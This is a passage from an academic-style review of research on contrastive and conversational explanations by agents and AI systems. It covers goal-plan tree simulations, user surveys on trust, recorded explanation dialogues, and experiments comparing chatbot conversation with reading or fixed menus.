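Davies and Esfandiari's method gives a different kind of answer from Winikoff's. In their example, a household robot orders beer online instead of fetching one from the fridge. Winikoff's method would report that the robot did not believe there was beer in the fridge. Theirs finds the log entry where the robot stopped believing there was beer there, so the asker can see when it happened. However, the method works only if the asker states the foil.

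### A simulation of answer length

To measure how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal-plan trees of at least 20 nodes. Each goal had two to five branches, and no tree was more than five levels deep. Winikoff based these settings on an existing tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, the software created a run in which the agent performed that action, then compared the full answer with the contrastive answer for each valid foil.

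A contrastive answer can't be longer than the full one, because the method only removes reasons. Once the full answer has more than about ten reasons, the median contrastive answer stays roughly the same size however long the full one gets. This makes sense because a full answer collects reasons from every level of the tree and from earlier actions, whereas a contrastive answer starts at the fork. Contrastive answers were also substantially shorter for two trees that other researchers had written, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

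The simulation gives every valid foil equal weight, but people wouldn't ask about them equally often. If askers mostly wonder about large alternatives, such as the shop instead of the kitchen, the forks will be high in the tree and the savings will be smaller. The simulation also measures answers by the number of reasons they contain, and a short answer may omit the reason the asker wanted.

### What the survey compared

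Winikoff then recruited people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and received 161 responses. Winikoff excluded 12 people who failed both attention checks, one of which asked whether autonomous systems should be made out of cheese, and 18 who failed one. Winikoff also excluded 27 people whose answer to a single question about trust didn't match their answers to a longer set, which left 104. This last step removed a fifth of the people who had passed both attention checks, based on their answers about trust, one of the outcomes under study.

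Participants read three scenarios about a pancake robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, another read contrastive ones, and a third read only what the system did. At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

| What the system did | Reasons in the full explanation | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
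| 1. Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| 2. Robot mixed the ingredients by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3. Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full |
| 4. Drone flew towards a charging station after agreeing to guide a responder | 4 | It was not at the charging station | Full |
| 5. Drone gave supplies to a responder | 7 | It is at the responder's location, holding supplies that it has not yet delivered | No significant preference |
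| 6. Drone flew towards the depot | 7 | It is not holding the supplies and not at the depot | Divided |

These explanations are a limited test of the method. None of them includes a valuing, the kind of reason that people favoured in the earlier surveys. None has more than seven reasons, so the survey didn't test the longer explanations that were shortened most in the simulation. In the last two scenarios, the full explanation also seems to contain a mistake. It mentions a task to guide the responder, but the drone had accepted a request to deliver supplies. The contrastive versions leave that reason out, which could make them look better even if contrast itself didn't help.

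### Trust, understanding and correctness

Participants trusted both the robot and the drone more after contrastive explanations than after full ones, and both differences were statistically significant. With contrastive explanations, median trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone.

The paper gives inconsistent medians for full explanations. One passage gives 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another gives the reverse. The paper's only table lists just the hypotheses and whether the data supported them, so it doesn't show which passage is correct. Contrastive explanations score higher either way, by between a third and two thirds of a point.

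People who read no explanation had median trust scores of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Both were higher than the scores for full explanations in either version, although the differences weren't significant.

Participants also rated how well they understood each decision. Contrastive explanations did significantly better in only one scenario, the robot mixing by hand (p = 0.04). With six separate tests, the chance of at least one result like that is about one in four even if contrastive explanations make no difference. The two groups also rated the explanations' quality and level of detail similarly.

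The survey then asked whether the system had done what it should. In the first two scenarios, people who read contrastive explanations were more confident that it had done so than people who read full ones. In the third and fourth, people who read full explanations were less confident than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that a long or complex explanation may reduce confidence. Length doesn't fit the pattern very well, though, because the full explanations in the third and fourth scenarios had only four reasons each, and the ones with seven didn't significantly reduce confidence compared with no explanation.

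The third and fourth scenarios are also the ones where people preferred the full explanation when they saw both. So the explanation people say they prefer may also make them doubt a sensible decision.

I would be cautious about treating higher trust as a success here. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, and all six scenarios show them behaving reasonably, so the survey can't show whether contrastive explanations would also increase trust in a robot that had made a mistake. An account-taker would need to know that. The survey also didn't test participants' understanding by asking them to predict what either system would do next.

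### The wrong foil

Winikoff attributes the mixed preferences to some contrastive answers using a foil the participants weren't thinking of. In the third scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it. Both ways of flipping require the first side to be ready, so the method removed that reason and left "I have a spatula". This is a good answer for someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but it tells them nothing if they wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment. The answer also didn't mention tossing, so participants couldn't tell which question it answered.

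The same problem could explain the result in the fourth scenario, where the drone agreed to guide a responder and then flew towards a charging station. Most people would probably ask why it didn't guide the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. But the method used charging the battery as the foil. The drone would also charge because its battery was low, so the method removed that reason from the explanation. Participants instead read that the drone flew to the station "because I was not at the charging station".

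People guess unstated foils too, and experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) suggest that they do so by considering what the questioner probably expected before the event. According to the paper, stress can also signal the contrast in speech. "Why did you flip it with a *spatula*?" and "why did you *flip* it?" ask for different reasons, but the difference is easily lost in typed text. The paper also raises the possibility that explainers favour foils for which they have a coherent explanation. A program that did this could give a coherent answer to a different question from the one the user meant.

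Winikoff recommends letting the user state the foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) likewise argues that users must be able to ask explicitly why a plan contains A rather than B. Its method generates a plan containing B in response, so the user can see what the alternative would have involved. For the drone, that might be a plan in which it tries to guide the responder on a low battery.

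An asker may not realise that a foil is necessary until an answer misses the point. Someone who reads "I have a spatula" could then reply "no, why did you flip it *now*?" and get the right reason the second time. This gives some support to the idea that an adequate account may take more than one question, but it is an inference from the survey, whose participants read fixed answers and could not ask anything. Winikoff leaves interactive explanations, perhaps using Dennis and Oren's dialogue model, to future work.

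A system might also avoid the second question more often if it could predict the foil reliably. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes an experiment that compares predicted foils with random ones and with foils that people enter themselves. As its title indicates, answers that anticipate people's misunderstandings can help them make better decisions.

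### Assigning responsibility on the road

Omeiza, Webb and colleagues tested whether explanations help people work out who is at fault in *Towards Accountability*. Omeiza (2022) describes the study in detail in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*. The 101 participants looked at sequences of pictures showing a self-driving car in traffic. Each of four groups read one type of caption: what the car was doing, why it was doing it, why it was not doing something else, or what would happen if it did.

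Participants then took a 30-question quiz. Ten of the questions asked them to identify who had or hadn't broken the traffic rules in scenes without captions. The "why not" group did significantly better on these ten questions than each of the other groups, including the "why" group (p = 0.007). The type of explanation mattered most in collisions and in scenes with emergency vehicles.

The contrast may not account for all of the benefit. For one near miss, the "what" caption said only that the car had stopped to avoid a collision. The "why not" caption said that the car couldn't continue because another vehicle had pulled out of a side road, and added the rule that vehicles on side roads must yield. The researchers wrote the captions from templates. For near misses and collisions, the "why not" template called for an emphatic statement of the rule, whereas the "why" template called only for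 the offence in relation to a rule. A quiz about rule-breaking would favour people whose captions stated the rules more clearly, whether or not those captions named an alternative.

Most measures of trust fell during the study, and participants' quiz scores did not correlate with changes in their trust. The "why" group gave its captions the highest ratings, but the "why not" group had the highest average score, 20.2 out of 30 compared with 17.8. Ratings and trust would therefore have been poor measures of what participants had learned.

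This study bears more on accountability than Winikoff's survey does, but only on the part that involves judging who broke a rule. In the near misses and collisions, the offender was another road user, and the "why not" template for collisions included a reason why the self-driving car was in the right. Participants who answered correctly were therefore agreeing with an explanation from the car that favoured the car. A harder test would include collisions that the car had caused, with the car still providing the explanations.

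## What recorded conversations show about how people explain

The people in Winikoff's survey could not reply to the explanations they read, whereas listeners in ordinary conversation can. Several researchers have recorded and labelled explanations in conversation to see how listeners respond. The recordings contain many follow-up questions, but it is harder to tell from them whether a better first answer would have made those questions unnecessary.

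### Understanding well enough for the purpose

In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara about having a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". Clark and Brennan point out that Alan had to ask a well-formed question, and that he and Barbara also had to establish that she had understood it.

They call this process grounding. People look for evidence that what they said got across, and carry on until both sides believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

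The criterion depends on what is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines Don arranging to meet Michael. If Don hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that Michael has understood. A rover operator filling in a daily log might accept "terrain unsafe" without comment, while one about to override the stop would want to know exactly what "unsafe" meant. This gives some support to the first half of Cranefield and colleagues' claim, but grounding only concerns how sure the parties need to be that they understand each other, not which reasons belong in the answer.

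The support for a series of questions is weaker. Grounding requires some response from the listener, so if nobody can reply to a report, its author has to guess whether readers understood it. But the response can be as simple as a nod, and more turns are necessary only when there isn't enough evidence that the listener understood.

Recordings are also weak evidence that speakers keep track of what they share with a listener. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that much of the evidence for this fits a simpler theory: a speaker who seems to allow for the listener's knowledge may just be using their own, which the listener happens to have too. It therefore calls for experiments that hold the information constant and vary only whether both people share it, a control that recorded interviews lack.

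### The WHY and HOW commands

Early question-answering programs gave explanations without any grounding. MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, used hand-written rules to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics. Users could ask "why?" when it requested information and "how?" when it reached a conclusion.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, describes how such systems produced their answers. They reasoned backwards, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for rules that would establish it. The conditions in those rules became new goals, and the program asked the user about anything it couldn't work out. Suppose a much simpler program has two made-up rules:

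- If the patient has a blood infection and no penicillin allergy, recommend penicillin.
- If bacteria grew in the patient's blood sample, the patient has a blood infection.

Before it can recommend penicillin, the program has to establish that the patient has a blood infection, so it asks whether bacteria grew in the sample. If the user types WHY, the program lists its unfinished goals, which are to establish the infection and then to decide on penicillin. If the user types HOW after the recommendation, it lists the deductions it made, from the sample to the infection to the drug.

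These answers were faithful, since they came directly from the program's own reasoning, but Gilbert reports that they were often hard to understand because they followed the structure of the rule base. They included internal steps such as arithmetic and repeated any deduction the program had made twice. A user who wanted an overview got a very detailed account. The program did not adapt its answers to what the user already knew or expected. The engineers who maintained the rules did find the answers helpful for debugging, because they knew the rules behind each step.

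Questions about what the program had not concluded were even harder to answer, since its record covered only the rules that had succeeded. Gilbert argues that adding the failed rules would not have been enough, because a conclusion can fail to follow for an indefinite number of reasons, and the program would need a way to identify the relevant ones.

A system that had only a record of its deductions could not explain an answer another way when a user didn't understand it. Gilbert describes two remedies that researchers had tried. BLAH, a 1980 program, improved the first answer. It kept a list of what the user supposedly knew, removed those items from the explanation, and broke the rest into smaller parts. Johanna Moore and William Swartout instead prepared for a second answer by storing the plan behind each explanation, so that the program could find the part that had caused trouble and explain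 it differently.

Gilbert preferred dialogue, largely because programs had too little information about their users to predict what those users needed. This was a judgment about the technology of 1989. It supports dialogue as a practical choice but does not show that a well-informed program would need it.

Studies from that period also disagreed about how often people want explanations. Conversations between people contained many explanations, but people talking to computers seldom asked for one, even when a hidden person was writing the computer's replies. Gilbert suggests these people may not have expected a useful answer. So a low number of questions is poor evidence that an explanation was adequate.

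### Nearly four hundred explanations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out to build a dialogue protocol from transcripts, because existing ones such as Walton's started from an idealised model. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from four kinds of source:

| Source | Dialogues | Participants |
|---|---|---|
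| Supreme Court transcripts | 145 | One person explaining to several |
| Journalists' interviews | 118 | One person explaining to another |
| Chatbot conversations | 85 | A program explaining to a person in 68, a person to a program in 17 |
| Question-and-answer sessions on Reddit | 50 | Several people on each side |

The researchers labelled the transcripts by hand with 17 codes, such as why-question, acknowledgement and counter-argument. In every type of source, a dialogue typically contained several "what" questions, explanations and acknowledgements. The researchers treated a dialogue as over once a question raised a new topic, so the explanations in each one were all about the same topic. People argued with the explanations they got, except on Reddit and in the chatbot conversations.

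In the resulting protocol, a dialogue can open with a question or an explanation. The explainer may ask for clarification before answering. The listener can then acknowledge or dispute the answer, or ask a follow-up question. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation, and the explanation can continue once the argument ends. Unlike Walton's later version, the protocol has no examination stage, so an acknowledgement counts as understanding.

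Madumal and colleagues then tried the protocol on 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. A program predicted the opponent's plans, partly from the opponent's eye movements, and players could discuss the predictions with it by text. Of 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players departed from it, for example by starting an argument before getting an answer to their last question. The high score is less impressive because a hidden researcher wrote the program's messages and followed the protocol when writing them.

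The court transcripts are the closest of these sources to accountability, since lawyers must answer judges who will decide the case. But lawyers usually defend a client's position rather than their own conduct. The codes classify what each person said but don't record whether the judges found the answers sufficient.

### One expert, five listeners

*5 Levels*, an online video series by the magazine Wired, comes closer to a controlled comparison because an expert explains the same subject to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) compiles 65 of these conversations on 13 subjects, including black holes and blockchain. Five freelancers each labelled all 1,550 turns. They agreed only moderately about what a turn contributed to the explanation, scoring 0.43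 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so small differences between categories mean little.

When an expert explains the same subject to different listeners, the conversations differ considerably. The share of turns about a related topic rose from 8.4% with children to 30.9% with colleagues. Statements giving information rose from 34.0% to 52.9% of turns, while questions that check something became less common. This is good evidence that experts think different listeners need different explanations. But the programme's format also requires five different explanations, and nobody tested whether a teenager would have understood the undergraduate's version.

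The experts and their listeners built up shared information through a series of queries, as Cranefield and colleagues expected, but the experts asked 263 questions and the listeners only 110. Many of the experts' questions checked what the listener knew. The experts tested prior knowledge in 111 turns and understanding in 56. In an accountability relation, by contrast, the person receiving the explanation has the right to ask questions.

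Speakers signalled that they had not understood in 17 turns, about 1% of the total, whereas listeners requested an explanation in 95. Most of these requests therefore don't seem to be attempts to fix a failed explanation. But the freelancers gave each turn only one label, so they may have used the request label for some questions that also showed confusion. People may also be reluctant to look confused on camera, and Wachsmuth and Alshomary note that the producers seem to have cut the videos slightly.

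### A doctor's reasons for an X-ray

*What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026), a more recent doctoral thesis from the University of Gothenburg, looks at explanations of particular judgments. It analyses 12 medical dialogues with a total of 130 utterances. Four come from Norwegian hospital consultations, two from a Swedish textbook, and six from American anaesthesiologists talking during brain surgery.

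One of the Norwegian patients asked about a proposed X-ray. The table paraphrases a shortened version of the exchange, with labels based on Berman's analysis:

| What happens | Label |
|---|---|
| The doctor proposes an X-ray of the patient's lungs. | Recommendation |
| The patient asks why. | Request for a reason |
| The doctor replies that the patient's blood oxygen is a bit lower than one would expect. | Evidence |
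| The patient asks how high it is. | Request for detail |
| The doctor says 93%, and mentions 95% as roughly what one would expect. | Detail |
| The patient asks what low oxygen means, and whether it is a sign of poor lung function. | Request for the missing step |
| The doctor calls it very unspecific, and wants to see that there is nothing obvious in the lungs. | Missing step, in vague terms |

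Berman calls this a chained inference. Low oxygen may mean something is wrong with the lungs, and that possibility is the reason for an X-ray. In the first answer, the doctor gave the measurement but skipped the middle step, so the patient had to ask for it.

The doctor could have said all of it in one sentence: "Your oxygen is 93%, slightly low, which can mean a lung problem, so I'd like an X-ray." The exchange therefore doesn't show that an adequate answer needed several turns. Berman suspects that the doctor was vague to avoid worrying the patient. If so, the follow-up questions helped because the doctor was holding something back, not because the right reasons were hard to predict. An account-taker may well also have to draw out reasons that were held back.

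Later in the consultation, the doctor said that almost everyone routinely gets this X-ray. That may have been the real reason, in which case the oxygen level was a justification but not a faithful explanation. The transcript doesn't show which reason was the real one, because it contains only what the doctor said.

People rarely asked for reasons explicitly in these dialogues, even though Berman found the Norwegian ones by searching for the word "why". Doctors mostly gave their reasons unprompted. For example, one suggested a new antidepressant because the patient had taken the old one for over two months, at an increased dose, without any effect. How much speakers interpreted a measurement depended on the listener. An anaesthesiologist could tell a colleague that a patient's blood pressure was 177 without interpreting the number, whereas doctors told patients whether a value was high, low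 or normal.

### Checking the reasons against a known program

Berman got around the problem of hidden reasons by running an experiment in which the researcher knew how the program had reached its judgment. Participants rated ten pieces of music, and a statistical model estimated their personality from the ratings. They then chatted in pairs. One person, the operator, could see their partner's results and charts of how the model had calculated them, while the partner could only ask questions. In nine of the 35 chats, the pair discussed the basis of the results.

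Operators' reasons mostly matched the charts, but some operators made up their own. One asked whether the other person enjoyed death metal, heard "not particularly", and said that this explained a slightly negative score for neuroticism. The model worked from general properties such as loudness and tempo and had no information about death metal as such. The other person could not see the charts, so they could not tell that the explanation was invented. Follow-up questions may not expose such an error if the operator can keep improvising.

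Another participant asked why they were neurotic. The operator replied that the score was minus 1.2, and the participant worked out that this meant they were not neurotic. The question assumed something false, so no reason could have answered it. Under Cranefield and colleagues' definition, replying that there is no answer would probably be valid for such a question, but it would not correct the false belief.

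Berman built a dialogue model that handles both patterns. For a chained inference, the program can start with either the measurement or the intermediate conclusion, and give the rest if the user asks. The designer has to supply the rule for choosing which comes first. When a question presupposes something that conflicts with the program's information, the program rejects the presupposition. If it lacks the information to answer, it reports that. Automated tests confirmed that the model could reproduce the human dialogues as Berman had rewritten them, with a program as the explainer. Future studies will need to test whether the model helps users understand a prediction.

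### Why people leave things out

Gilbert suggests that first answers are so often incomplete because finding out what a listener knows takes effort. A speaker can instead presume that the listener already knows everything necessary, and let them ask if not. Gilbert calls this strategy "maximum presumption" and thinks that people use it most of the time, except in settings such as teaching. It saves effort because mistakes are easy to notice and repair.

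If that is right, frequent follow-up questions are partly a result of speakers choosing to say little at first. They could have said more, but that would have bored some listeners. Counting the questions can't show how many a fuller answer would have prevented. To find out, researchers would have to give similar people different first answers and compare what they understood and what they still needed to ask.

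These conversations also show more about how people explain things than about how they account for their own decisions. All 65 of the Wired conversations teach a subject, and the participants in Berman's chats were discussing a personality test that neither of them had designed. The medical dialogues do include people defending their own decisions. During one operation, a trainee anaesthesiologist wanted to insert a breathing tube through the patient's mouth, but a senior colleague preferred the nose, saying that the oral route requires much more sedation. The trainee replied that in their experience it required none, and that this patient needed a larger tube, which would only fit through the mouth.

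The trainee and the person who made the decision understood each other's reasons but still disagreed, and more explanation might not have settled the matter. The trainee could challenge the decision but had no authority over the person who made it.

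## Experiments that compare conversation with other forms of explanation

Recordings show that listeners ask follow-up questions, but not how well they would have understood without asking. An experiment can test this by letting some people ask questions while others only read. Several researchers have run similar experiments, but most concern programs that classify or predict, and few concern agents that plan.

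### A hidden expert and fifteen minutes of reading

One of the earlier experiments used image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) recruited 120 people from an online forum and from a university's students and staff. Each person saw explanations from either LIME or Grad-CAM, two methods that mark the parts of a picture that most influenced the classifier.

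Three classifiers had given the same label to each of the test's five pictures, so only the marked regions differed. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures. For a picture of a Siamese cat, the right choice was the classifier that relied on the cat's head and body and ignored the background. Guessing would get about a third of the answers right.

Half the participants then chatted with what they believed was a program, but a human expert typed the replies. The other half saw a timer instead of the chat window and spent 15 minutes, the average length of a chat, reading about the classifier, the explanation method and a worked example. Everyone then took the same test again.

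| Explanation method | Group | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME | Reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Reading | 81% | 79% |

With either method, the conversation group gained 12 percentage points more than the reading group, or 0.6 of a question on a five-question test. The difference was statistically significant.

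The explanation method mattered much more than conversation did. People who had only read about Grad-CAM scored 79%, while people who had discussed LIME at length with an expert scored 53%. Some of this gap may come from the test, because one method's markings may have made the classifiers easier to tell apart. Even so, a clearer first explanation might help people more than a conversation about a confusing one.

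The chats averaged 27.4 turns, and participants asked 397 questions in all, many of them about basic machine learning or how the explanation method worked. The readers never saw the experts' answers, which added information, such as what a deep learning model is, as well as conversation. A good beginner's guide might therefore have produced part of the same gain.

Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. After the conversations, the average rating was 5.3 for LIME and 5.4 for Grad-CAM, although the LIME group got about half the test right and the Grad-CAM group nearly all of it. The ratings were therefore a poor guide to who could use the explanations.

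*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the hidden expert with a program. The researchers started with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles pictures and text, and had it write practice conversations about explanation methods. They used a second program to remove answers that looked false, trained the model on the rest, and then repeated the process with the improved model.

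Sixty people took the classifier test. Twenty chatted with the trained model, 20 chatted with the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 read for 15 minutes. The study covered four explanation methods, so there were only five people for each combination of method and group. The table averages the results over the four methods.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Change in self-rated understanding (7-point scale) |
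|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 45% | 47% | About 0 |
| Original chatbot | 46% | 54% | +0.8 |
| Trained chatbot | 46% | 67% | +1.3 |

People could ask either chatbot anything they liked, but the trained chatbot's users gained 13 points more than the original chatbot's users, who gained only 6 points more than the readers. Three annotators checked 30 answers from each chatbot and rated 83% of the trained chatbot's answers as factually correct, compared with 72% of the original's. Each group had 20 people, so the sizes of these gains are uncertain, but the results suggest that being able to ask questions helps much less when the answers are poor.

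### One model with two sets of instructions

In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) varied how a single explainer conducted the conversation. The explainer was Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024, and it discussed one of three subjects with each participant: the board game Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle.

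For about half of the 277 participants, the researchers instructed the model only to act as an explainer. For the others, they also gave it detailed instructions to keep checking what the person understood and to adjust its explanations to that. After chatting for up to 15 minutes, participants judged 14 statements true or false and answered five multiple-choice questions that required them to apply what they had learned.

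The detailed instructions did change the conversations. Participants sent an average of 9.3 messages, compared with 8.2 under the basic instructions, and the model's replies were shorter, at 12.0 sentences instead of 17.8. Participants also gave the model a higher rating for its efforts to involve them and follow their understanding, at 4.1 out of 5 instead of 3.7.

Participants did not learn more on average under the detailed instructions than under the basic ones. They judged 74.6% of the true-or-false statements correctly under the detailed instructions and 75.1% under the basic ones, and scored 69.5% and 67.0% on the multiple-choice questions. Neither difference was significant. With groups of this size, the study would probably have detected a large benefit. The spread of scores on the true-or-false test makes a real average gain of more than three or four points unlikely.

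Scores on the true-or-false test varied more under the detailed instructions, with more people doing very well and more doing badly. Fichtel and colleagues think the checking helped some participants but the model adapted inconsistently. In 14 of the conversations under these instructions, the participant signalled that they had not understood. The model's language then became simpler in conversations about black holes and sleep, but in those about Quarto it became 38% more complex on a standard readability index. Newer models may well adapt better.

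Everyone in this study had a conversation, and nobody took the knowledge tests beforehand, so the study tests a style of questioning and not whether people need to ask questions at all. But it shows that a conversation can become more interactive, and feel more attentive, without people learning more from it.

### A language model that translates and a planner that supplies the facts

An operator questioning an agent often wants to know why it could not also do something else. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers such questions about plans. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match take up the same evening, so no plan can include both.

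Cooking and the match form a conflict, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller selection from the set. If $\tau(C)$ is the planning task with the goals in $C$, then

$$C \text{ is a conflict} \iff \tau(C) \text{ has no plan, and } \tau(G) \text{ has a plan for every } G \subset C$$

A correction is a set of goals that the parent could give up to make the rest achievable, where keeping any one of them would make the task impossible again. The two corrections here are giving up dinner and giving up the match. Every correction must contain at least one goal from each conflict, because any conflict left intact would still make the task impossible.

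Suppose the current plan includes the match, and the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system answers in three steps:

1. A language model classifies the question as one of six types, here a request for a way to achieve a goal, and matches "cook dinner" to a goal on the list.
2. A separate program, built on a conventional planner, works out what the parent would have to give up. Its result is a set that contains only the match.
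3. A second instance of the language model turns that result into a sentence telling the parent to cancel the match.

If the parent then asks for a clarification, the language model can answer from the results it already has, without consulting the planner again.

Fouilhé and colleagues divide the work this way because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. That reason may weaken as models improve, but the division also helps accountability, because an investigator can rerun the planner and check its result. The language model can still make mistakes when translating. The researchers reviewed 100 questions and found that the model had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. They did not measure whether the final sentences reported the planner's results accurately.

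### Free conversation against a menu of questions

The researchers tested the system on 131 people with a much harder version of the parent's afternoon, which had 19 goals with 224 conflicts and 313 corrections. Each goal was worth a set number of points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the achievable combination with the highest total, which was 27 points. Neither the planner nor the language model had the point values, so participants couldn't get the solution by asking for it.

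In the conversation group, 66 people could type any question or click on one that the system suggested. The other 65 chose questions from a fixed menu and received answers based on simple templates. The conversation group scored 20.8 on average and the menu group scored 20.5. Ten people in the conversation group and nine in the menu group reached the maximum score. Given the spread of scores, the true advantage of conversation is unlikely to be more than about two points. Yet the conversation group rated their interface significantly more helpful for improving their plans than the menu group rated theirs.

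Both groups asked a series of questions, so the experiment compared two ways of asking them rather than conversation with a one-shot explanation. Participants who chose questions from a menu asked 22.8 each on average, twice as many as the 11.4 in the conversation group. One typed question could cover more, however. For example, the system answered "can I add any other activity?" by checking every remaining activity separately. The experiment found that typing questions freely gave little or no advantage over choosing them from a menu.

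People probably need some way to ask questions in this task. A single report on all 224 conflicts would make it hard to find the few that affected the plan someone was considering, and the relevant conflicts changed whenever that person tried another combination. This is a better argument for a series of questions than the scores are, because both groups could ask questions.

The conversations were short. The median was two turns, a question and an answer, and the average was 4.3 because some conversations were much longer. However, a new conversation started with each draft plan, and people made several drafts.

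Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). There was no significant correlation in the menu group. One explanation is that answers in a conversation build on one another, so each further question is more useful. Another is that more able or motivated people both asked more questions and planned better. Clicking on a menu also takes less effort than typing a question, so the number of clicks may be a weaker sign of how hard someone was trying. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly vary how many questions people could ask.

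### Fewer turns and more right answers

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, described a similar division of labour for programs that make predictions. A language model selects a function, such as one that finds the most important factor in a prediction, and then reports the function's output in words. When the researchers tested the accuracy of these reports on two sets of questions, the output fully supported 93.6% and 91.5% of the model's answers. The remaining answers could mislead someone asking for an explanation, even when the function's output is correct.

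They then compared SimXAI with TalkToModel, an older system that interprets questions with a fixed grammar. Thirty people used both systems to answer multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Both systems used the same predictions and explanation tools. Participants got 92.1% of their answers right with SimXAI and 59.0% with TalkToModel. If the questions they marked as impossible to answer count as wrong, the scores are 84.1% and 53.3%.

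They also needed fewer turns with SimXAI, 10.0 on average instead of 12.4. One reason may be that TalkToModel handles follow-up questions badly. In one example, a user asked what the prediction would be if a patient's glucose were 50, and then asked, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept the glucose at 50 and changed the patient's body mass index to 105, whereas SimXAI changed the glucose. A longer conversation may just contain more corrections of such misunderstandings, so the number of turns is a poor measure of how much information two parties have come to share.

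Participants answered with the system still open, and some questions were about facts such as the number of factors in the data. Their scores show how well they could get information from the system, which is useful to an operator but is not the same as understanding. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested what people had taken in by making its conversational systems unavailable during the assessment.

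### When conversation makes people too trusting

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, asked 306 people to act as loan officers. Participants first judged from 11 facts whether an applicant was creditworthy. They then saw a program's prediction, with explanations, and could change their judgement. Some explored the explanations on a dashboard and others through a conversational interface. Both interfaces offered the same five kinds of explanation. The researchers also tried a version in which language-model agents ran the conversation.

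Conversation brought limited improvements in understanding and trust. But users of both interfaces relied on the program too much, accepting advice they should have rejected, and the language-model agents made this worse. He and colleagues suggest that the interfaces created an illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one understands how something works better than one does. Fluent answers can strengthen that illusion by making an explanation seem more plausible.

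This result is the most worrying for accountability. Someone who approves a bad decision because the program discussed it convincingly has done the account-taker's job badly, but would probably report high trust. Every system in Winikoff's survey behaved reasonably, so the survey could not have detected this problem.

Satisfaction can mislead in the same way even without a conversation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but give no useful information, and with no explanation at all. Participants practised a task and then took a test, in which the average error was 2.52 with useful explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice, so a satisfaction survey might not have revealed that one group's explanations were uninformative.

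### What differed between the groups

An experiment can isolate the effect of asking questions only if both groups get the same information. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) came closest to this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They gave 42 people a deliberately flawed model that predicted bicycle rentals, along with charts of how factors such as temperature and wind affected its predictions. One group could ask a language-model chatbot for help. The other had a fixed set of written questions and answers, based on common questions from a pretest and the topics the chatbot was designed to cover.

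Participants practised on 16 cases, then made new predictions without either kind of help. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model alone, so they had learned to correct some of its mistakes. The two groups did not differ in their predictions, understanding of the model or ability to identify where it went wrong.

Kruschel and colleagues had expected conversation to do better, and they treat these results as preliminary. With about 21 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference, around nine tenths of a standard deviation. Participants also made only modest use of the help, which may partly explain the result.

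| Experiment | Who could ask questions | Did the groups have the same information? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023 | Conversation group only | No, the expert added material that readers never saw |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Both chatbot groups | No, and the chatbots differed in accuracy |
| Fichtel and colleagues | Everyone | The same model, which chose what to tell each person |
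| Fouilhé and colleagues | Everyone | Yes, the same conflicts and corrections |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Everyone | Yes, but the older system often failed to deliver it |
| He and colleagues | Everyone, by conversation or dashboard | Yes, the same five kinds of explanation |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Conversation group only | Similar topics, but the chatbot could also discuss particular cases |

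The gains were clearest in experiments where one group received more information, or received it more accurately. Where both groups could easily get the same facts, conversation made little or no difference to performance. Seven experiments on different tasks can't establish a general rule, but the pattern suggests that the content of the answers matters more than the number of turns.

The human expert in the 2023 experiment knew what extra material to add because participants asked questions and their replies showed what they had missed, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. The extra material should therefore not be dismissed as a flaw in the design. The experiment is good evidence that conversation is a practical way to find out what a person needs to know, but it doesn't show whether the same material would have worked as well if supplied in advance.

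### The missing comparison

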